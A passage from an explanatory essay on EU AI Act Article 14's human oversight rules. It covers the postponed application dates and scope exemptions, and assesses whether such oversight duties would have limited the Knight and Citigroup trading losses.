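Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for checking compliance.

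Even then, Article 14 will leave out much of the work covered in the earlier cases. Cooley reports that most of the high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which will instead follow a separate machinery law. Under the new regulation, AI used only for convenience, automation or quality control unrelated to safety does not perform a safety function. In finance, *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a guide from another law firm, William Fry, mentions systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

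### Would it have helped Knight or Citigroup?

Article 14 would not have covered either firm's trading system, but we can ask whether meeting the same requirements would have changed the outcome.

Article 14 would probably have reduced the loss at Knight, because staff would have needed a reliable way to stop the router and a better monitoring tool than PMON. Stopping the router within a few minutes would have avoided most of the loss. But Article 14 requires only that people be able to stop a system and does not specify when they should, so Knight's engineers might still have tried to diagnose the fault first.

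Article 14 would not have prevented the fault either, because it concerns oversight while a system is in use, and Knight needed someone to check the eighth server before trading began. Gaube and colleagues recommend a separate layer of oversight in which people study a system's behaviour over time and redesign it if necessary. That might have led Knight to remove Power Peg years earlier. But Knight had failed to follow an existing SEC rule on automatic limits, so it might have neglected another rule.

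The requirements would probably have made less difference at Citigroup, where the trader could already refuse the warnings, cancel the basket and stop the algorithm. Article 14 does call for suitable interfaces, and Citigroup's warning window would have been hard to justify under that rule. A clearer screen might have revealed the error when the trader first created the basket, but the trader also accepted the final total, which was clearly visible.

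Citigroup's system was also carrying out a person's mistake, whereas Article 14 is mainly about people catching a machine's mistakes. One of its provisions requires people to check each other's work, but it applies only to systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A similar rule for very large baskets might have stopped the trade if the second person had asked how much the trader meant to sell.

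A hard limit on the whole basket would have been more dependable than a second person. Article 14 allows providers to build in such a limit but does not require one.
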